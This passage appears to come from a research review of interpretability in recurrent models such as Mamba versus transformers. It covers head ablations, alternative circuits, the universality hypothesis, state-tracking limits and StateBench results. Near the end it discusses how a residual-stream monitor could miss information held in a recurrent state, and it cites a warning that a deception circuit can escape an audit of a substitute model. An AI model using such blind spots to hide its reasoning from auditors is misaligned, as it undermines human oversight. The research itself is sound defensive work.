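Removing the BOS specialists in Mamba-2 also did more damage than removing random heads, but so did removing a second set of the same size, which Jiang and Zhang chose by taking the heads with the highest activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the two sets of 254 heads had only 13 in common, about as many as two random sets of that size would share. The small overlap may be partly due to the labelling rule, since a head that responds strongly to both BOS and newlines can't be a specialist.

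The table shows how much each set raised the loss, in nats, compared with random sets of the same size.

| Heads zeroed | 1.3B, after BOS | 1.3B, newlines | 2.7B, after BOS | 2.7B, newlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Most active heads | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Only the heads in both sets | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
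| Most active heads without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

The rest of the table weakens the suggestion from the first two rows that two nearly separate sets of heads do the same job. In the larger model, the second set's effect after BOS depends on the 13 shared heads, and removing its other 241 heads does no more damage than removing random ones. In the smaller model, removing the specialists without the shared heads does less damage than removing random heads. Both sets matter without the shared heads only for newlines in the larger model.

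Even there, the result does not show that the two sets are alternative circuits. Zeroing a set tests whether the model needs it, and a model could need both sets because they are parts of one larger circuit. Showing that either set is enough would require keeping it and removing the other. The table does show that many important heads are not labelled as specialists. Jiang and Zhang added these comparisons during revision, so they were not pre-registered.

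The dual heads illustrate the risk of inferring function from similar activity. Their timesteps respond almost identically to BOS and newlines (cosine similarity of about 0.9), but they could not replace the specialists. On WikiText-2, the text used for labelling, zeroing the larger model's 1,810 dual heads did 5.79 nats less damage to newline predictions than zeroing random heads. The similarity was already weak evidence, because random heads matched for depth also reached 0.82 to 0.86.

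### Timesteps and outputs

If the specialists matter because of their large timesteps, changing those timesteps should hurt the model. In Mamba-2 it barely did. Removing the part of the timestep that depends on the input, or replacing it with a median value, changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats. Zeroing the same heads' outputs raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The timestep therefore helps to find important heads without explaining why they are important. (Timesteps can matter elsewhere in Mamba-2, as the phone-book experiment by Yarden and colleagues showed.)

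Large timesteps may explain little of the effect after BOS in either Mamba or Mamba-2. Changing the timestep to a median value raised the original Mamba's loss after BOS by only 0.30 nats, although the same change raised the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba's loss on newlines by 3.03. Zeroing the timestep at 130 million parameters raised Mamba's loss after BOS by 3.02 nats, most of the 3.97 from zeroing the output. Mamba seems to differ from Mamba-2 in this respect, but zeroing the timestep is not equivalent in the two architectures. In Mamba, it stops the channel from writing anything to its state, whereas in Mamba-2 a learned constant keeps the timestep above zero.

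### Finding a hidden fact

The specialists also matter for retrieval. Jiang and Zhang hid a fact in 1,024 tokens of text and counted a trial as a success if the average loss on the answer was below 3 nats. The largest Mamba and Mamba-2 models each succeeded in all 30 trials. Both failed every trial when the BOS specialists were zeroed, but succeeded in all 30 when a single random set was zeroed instead.

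A stricter control replaced the random set with non-specialists that had the strongest timestep activity in each layer. Mamba-2 still succeeded every time, but Mamba always failed. On this task, then, intervening on a different set of units does the same damage in the original Mamba. Jiang and Zhang present Mamba as the simpler case, where the labelled channels account for the effect, but they did not test a second set in it as they did for Mamba-2.

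It is also unclear whether the failure is specific to retrieval. Mamba-2's loss on the answer rose to 9.70 nats, compared with 10.8 for guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. Retrieval may have failed because losing the specialists damaged the model's predictions generally.

### Whether zeroing is too blunt

Zeroing a unit can hurt a model's performance even if the unit carries no information about the particular input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zeroed 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small transformer, while it answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect either. The model relied on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, which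 showed no sign of carrying information about the particular question.

The BOS specialists could be similar. Every text starts with the same BOS token, with nothing before it, so a head stores the same thing there each time, and zeroing removes that constant. Jiang and Zhang's grid included an intervention that sets the gate to its mean, but the comparisons above all use zeroing. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from another text would show how much of the damage comes from losing information about the text itself.

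Yavuz's neurons show that comparing with random units does not solve this problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Ablating circuits made of whole components did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size, but the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs.

### The same problem in transformers

A transformer can also have more than one circuit for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for several subgraphs that each perform indirect object identification (IOI), with a penalty for reusing edges. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that share only 96. Each picks the right name every time when all other edges are zeroed. This is stronger evidence for alternative circuits than the Mamba-2 result, because each subgraph can do the task by itself.

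Chen and colleagues argue that both subgraphs are active in the intact model, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. Their smallest example gives reason to doubt that this is always true. This subgraph has three edges, which carry the input through the first MLP to the values of one late attention head and then to the output, and it answers correctly 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had classified that head as a negative name-mover, which lowers the score of names it attends to. With its queries and keys cut off, the head presumably attends equally to every token, so it would lower the repeated name's score twice as much as the other name's. If so, the subgraph solves IOI by counting names, which is not how the intact model solves it.

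The overlap also depends on the test. Chen and colleagues ran automated circuit discovery (ACDC) several times, changing only the order in which it examined the heads. The edges common to all runs made up 4% of those found in at least one run when activations were replaced with zeros, and 29% when they were replaced with activations from another prompt.

Gentler interventions do not entirely remove the problem. Yavuz patched 12 neurons in three small transformers to change their answers to two-step questions. Among the questions where patching the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no shared neurons could each change it alone for 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

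Different circuits can still share a mechanism, however. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 copying circuits from five Pythia models, using groups of tokens that were rare or common in the training data. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with one group of tokens also helped with copying the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

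Jiang and Zhang suspect that the problem in Mamba-2 comes from heads whose channels share a timestep, partly because they did not see the problem in Pythia. But in Pythia they tested only dual heads, not a second set of heads chosen by another rule, and the studies above found several circuits for one task in ordinary transformers. A shared timestep may make the problem worse, but it can't be the only cause.

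To test any claim to have found "the" circuit, they recommend choosing a second set of units by a different rule and ablating the parts that the two sets do not share, which takes only two extra runs. Of the circuits in recurrent models described so far, layer 39 in mamba-370m comes closest to passing such a test, because separate searches over different prompts all selected it. But those searches compared whole layers, and a layer can be indispensable even if many different sets of channels inside it could perform its function.

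## What a shared mechanism would mean for interpretability

A circuit from GPT-2 is a useful guide to Mamba only if networks with different designs learn similar features and circuits. The universality hypothesis is that they do. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 after studying convolutional image-recognition networks.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that models converge on the same algorithms, from a strong claim, that their internal representations also converge. Recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak claim. Support for the strong claim usually comes from measures of similarity between two models' representations, and recent studies have found such results fragile.

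### Three senses of "the same mechanism"

Two models can have the same behaviour, take the same intermediate steps, or use the same components. Induction shows how these come apart. Suppose a text reads "7 K 2 M 7" and three models all predict "K":

- A transformer records at "K" that the previous token was "7". A head in a later layer then uses the final "7" to find that record.
- A Mamba combines "7" and "K" in its convolution, stores the pair in its recurrent state one token later, at "2", and looks it up in the same layer.
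- A pointer model, invented for this example, works out that the first "7" is in position 1 and returns whatever is in position 2.

The transformer and Mamba behave alike and also share internal steps. Both associate "7" with "K" and later retrieve that association, though they use different components at different positions. The pointer model never associates the two tokens.

Activation patching can reveal this difference. In the text "2 M 7 K 7", all three models again predict "K", but the first "7" is now in position 3. The patch copies what each model uses for its lookup at the last token from this text into the original one. The pointer model receives "position 3", fetches position 4 and predicts "M". The transformer and Mamba receive "7", which they already had, so they still predict "K". Barez and colleagues suggest this kind of test to check whether an interpretable substitute computes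 its answers the way the original model does. It works equally well for comparing two architectures.

Saying that models use "the same steps" is more informative when the steps are described in more detail. "Combine related tokens, then look up the result" describes induction, gather-and-aggregate and the hash-table circuit, but it would also describe almost any model that can do the task. A claim of shared mechanism is more useful if it is backed by an intervention that would have had a different result if the steps had been different.

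### Reasons to expect convergence

Different architectures might share a mechanism because the task requires it, but this argument covers only steps that every solution needs. It could explain why Mamba and transformers both recall facts at the subject's last token. However, Chen and colleagues found two almost separate circuits for indirect object identification within a single GPT-2, so that task evidently does not determine which circuit a model uses.

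Models can also agree because they were trained on the same text. Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, so training could have produced a feature for "more or less" in each. Their agreement therefore doesn't show whether models trained on different text would also agree. Some of it may not come from learning at all, since sparse autoencoders find single-token features in untrained transformers too.

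Distillation is a more extreme case, since Llamba learned partly by reproducing its teacher's attention matrices. Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0-H are better evidence because they were trained separately, yet their recurrent blocks can partly replace each other. But both are hybrids, and their training text probably overlaps.

The mathematical argument is state-space duality, which Dao and Gu set out in *Transformers are SSMs*. A Mamba-2 head can compute the same output token by token with the recurrent state or all at once with the implicit attention matrix, in which $C$ plays the mathematical role of a query and $B$ that of a key. Barez and colleagues list the duality among initial results suggesting that some transformer findings reflect general properties of neural networks.

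However, the duality relates Mamba-2 to linear attention, and most transformers use softmax attention. The difference matters for retrieval. Suppose a text lists 1,000 keys and later repeats each one once as a query. Perfect lookup needs a 1,000-by-1,000 block of weights with ones at the matches and zeros elsewhere. This block has rank 1,000, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. In a Mamba-2 head with a state dimension of 128, any block of weights from earlier inputs to later outputs has rank at most 128, so the head can only approximate the lookup. Softmax attention can get arbitrarily close to perfect lookup, even with two-dimensional keys, if the keys are spaced around a circle and the scores are multiplied by a large enough constant.

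The duality also covers only what a layer can compute, so it doesn't predict what the layer will learn in training. In Arora and colleagues' small recall models, where the convolution was placed mattered more than the mathematical relationship between the layers.

### Reasons to expect divergence

Because recurrent models have a fixed-size memory, they should tend to form different circuits from transformers. A recurrent layer has to select what to store as it processes the text, so some of the computation that a transformer does at the question's tokens must happen earlier, at the tokens that state the facts. The two architectures will probably differ most when a long text comes before the question.

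The architectures also differ in what they can compute. The standard example is a game in which one of five cups hides a ball. Someone swaps two cups at a time, and the player must say where the ball ends up. The order of the swaps matters. If the ball starts under cup 1, swapping 1 with 2 and then 2 with 3 moves it to 3, but the same swaps in reverse order leave it under 2. Theorists call the general version, tracking all five cups, the $S_5$ word problem.

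Mamba's update can't perform a swap, because each number in its state only shrinks by its own factor and takes in new input. Nothing moves from one entry to another. A delta rule can do it. Leaving out decay and new input, the update multiplies the state by $I - \beta k k^\top$. With the key $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, this matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \text{ for } \beta = 1, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \text{ for } \beta = 2 .$$

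At $\beta = 1$, both entries become their average, so they are indistinguishable. At $\beta = 2$, they swap places. This requires a negative eigenvalue (here −1, since the update reverses the direction of $k$), which Gated DeltaNet can have only if its designers allow $\beta$ to exceed 1.

Peng and colleagues proved that RWKV-7's more general rule can solve the $S_5$ problem with one layer and recognise every regular language (a pattern that a machine with finitely many states can check) with a constant number of layers. But their released language models allow only part of the range of negative eigenvalues, because allowing more made training unstable, so the theorem describes these models less well than it describes the design.

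### An unproved conjecture

The claim that transformers and Mamba can't solve the $S_5$ problem at every length depends on a conjecture, which most theorists believe, that the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using gates that count their inputs. In NC¹, each gate takes only a few inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. According to *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026), everything that transformers and simple recurrent models such as Mamba can compute lies in TC⁰. The $S_5$ problem is among the hardest in NC¹, so if one of these models solved it at every length, the two classes would be equal.

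By late 2026, nobody had proved that some NC¹ problem lies beyond all TC⁰ circuits. Allender, Pochuev and colleagues note in *Topology inside NC^1* (2026) that even circuits weaker than TC⁰ might, as far as anyone knows, solve every problem in EXP, a far larger class than NC¹. Such a proof would have ruled this out. In November 2026, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. But that proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, as Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

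Even a proof would concern inputs of unlimited length, and a transformer with enough layers can track swaps in short texts, so experiments are more informative in practice. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which sorts state tracking into four levels by the kind of assignment a program makes to its variables. The researchers trained models of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000.

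| Kind of assignment | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet, $\beta$ up to 1 | Gated DeltaNet, $\beta$ up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | gets worse on longer sequences | perfect at all lengths | perfect at all lengths |
| Set again to a new value | gets worse on longer sequences | perfect at all lengths | perfect at all lengths |
| Add to the current value | gets worse on longer sequences | perfect at all lengths | perfect at all lengths |
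| Swap two variables | not fully learned | learned, but fails just beyond the training lengths | learned, and holds to about 10 times the training lengths |

The last row fits the theory well. The other rows show that computing power doesn't fully explain the results, because transformers should in principle be able to handle variables that are set once at any length. Position encoding probably matters too, since transformers with rotary position embeddings kept working up to about ten times the training length, while those without position embeddings failed immediately.

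The third row was a surprise. Its values wrap around after a maximum, as on a clock, and an earlier proof implied that a linear recurrent model without negative eigenvalues can't track even the simplest such cycle, which alternates between odd and even. But that proof assumed exact arithmetic, and the StateBench paper constructs a Gated DeltaNet that can track the cycle by exploiting rounding. It is unknown whether the trained models also rely on rounding, but a theorem about an architecture can evidently depend on whether the arithmetic is exact.

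The results for pretrained models are more discouraging for interpretability. Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters and its hybrid version, which allows negative eigenvalues, both did well on variables set once but reached only about 90% on reassignment. On swaps, they scored no better than chance at any length. A recurrent layer may be able to run a swapping circuit that no transformer could, but these language models don't seem to have one.

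### What changes for an auditor

If two models share only their behaviour, understanding the internals of one doesn't help explain the other. If they also share components, a detector built for one can run on the other. The evidence on induction and retrieval mostly supports an intermediate case, in which an auditor who has studied one model knows what to look for in the other but still has to find where it is.

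Methods that need only a residual stream, such as probes, lenses, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, run on recurrent models with little change. Suppose, though, that an auditor wants to know whether a model has linked a customer's name to the code that follows it. In a transformer's induction circuit, the link is visible in the residual stream at the code, but in Mamba-130M's circuit it may not appear in the residual stream until later text requires it. Before then, a monitor could read every residual vector and find both the name and the code, yet miss the link between them.

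Transformers also keep information outside the current token's residual vector, in their stored keys and values. But each key and value is computed from the residual vector at one position, so a complete record of the residual stream covers that information too. A recurrent state mixes contributions from many tokens and weakens or erases some of them. To learn which ones remain, the auditor has to read the state or rerun the layer's updates. Removing a concept is also harder, because deleting it from the residual stream at one token leaves whatever earlier tokens put into the state, where it can still affect the next token.

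Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering, tuned lenses, knowledge editing and circuit analysis to models such as Mamba and RWKV with varying success, but that it remains open which findings depend on the architecture. They ask how recurrent states store and update information, how to trace causes across state updates, and whether states use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions. The nearly orthogonal codes in Koren and colleagues' hash-table circuit partly answer the last question, but only for simplified models trained on recall.

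The survey also warns that if researchers find no deception circuit in an interpretable substitute, the original model may still have one. The same caution should apply when a developer audits a transformer and then deploys a hybrid distilled from it.

Recurrent models may be harder to interpret than transformers. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, describes Mamba's components as less interpretable than those of standard attention. But Singh's ratings come from one person and mainly reflect which tools exist for each design, so a low score need not mean that a model is inherently opaque. Singh also cautions that visible attention weights do not reliably identify the algorithm a model uses, so transformers have less of an advantage than it appears.

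### An experiment that would isolate architecture

Much of the uncertainty comes from comparing models that differ in several ways at once. A cleaner experiment would train attention models and Gated DeltaNets of the same size, each with and without a short convolution, because the convolution rather than the recurrence may let Mamba perform induction in one layer. Every model would be trained on the same text in the same order, with five random seeds for each design. Repeating these runs on a second text collection would show how much of the agreement between the models comes from the data, and would bring the total to 40 training runs.

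The causal tests would also have to match across architectures. For each task, the researchers would write down the proposed steps in advance and list the same kinds of places to patch in every model: the residual stream, each layer's output, and everything the layer retains from earlier text, whether as keys and values or as a recurrent state and recent convolution inputs. A broader search in one architecture would find more matches there by chance.

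A test of whether a description carries over to another architecture should also include models of the original architecture trained from other seeds. Suppose a description of one transformer's steps predicts the effect of 90% of patches in that model, 80% in transformers trained from other seeds and 75% in Gated DeltaNets. Accuracy falls 10 points with the change of seed and only 5 more with the change of architecture. Without the other seeds, one would attribute the whole 15-point drop to architecture.

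Parts of this experiment already exist. Peng and colleagues released three RWKV-7 models trained on the Pile, the dataset also used to train Pythia and Mamba, to allow comparisons between architectures. StateBench pretrained a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet and a hybrid of 275 million parameters on the same data, but ran only behavioural tests on them. Results from small models would not settle the question for large ones, because the number of blocks directing retrieval varied with model size in Qwen3.5. Olmo 3 and its hybrid version are a natural pair for repeating the tests at 7 billion parameters, though a single pair can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the random seed.
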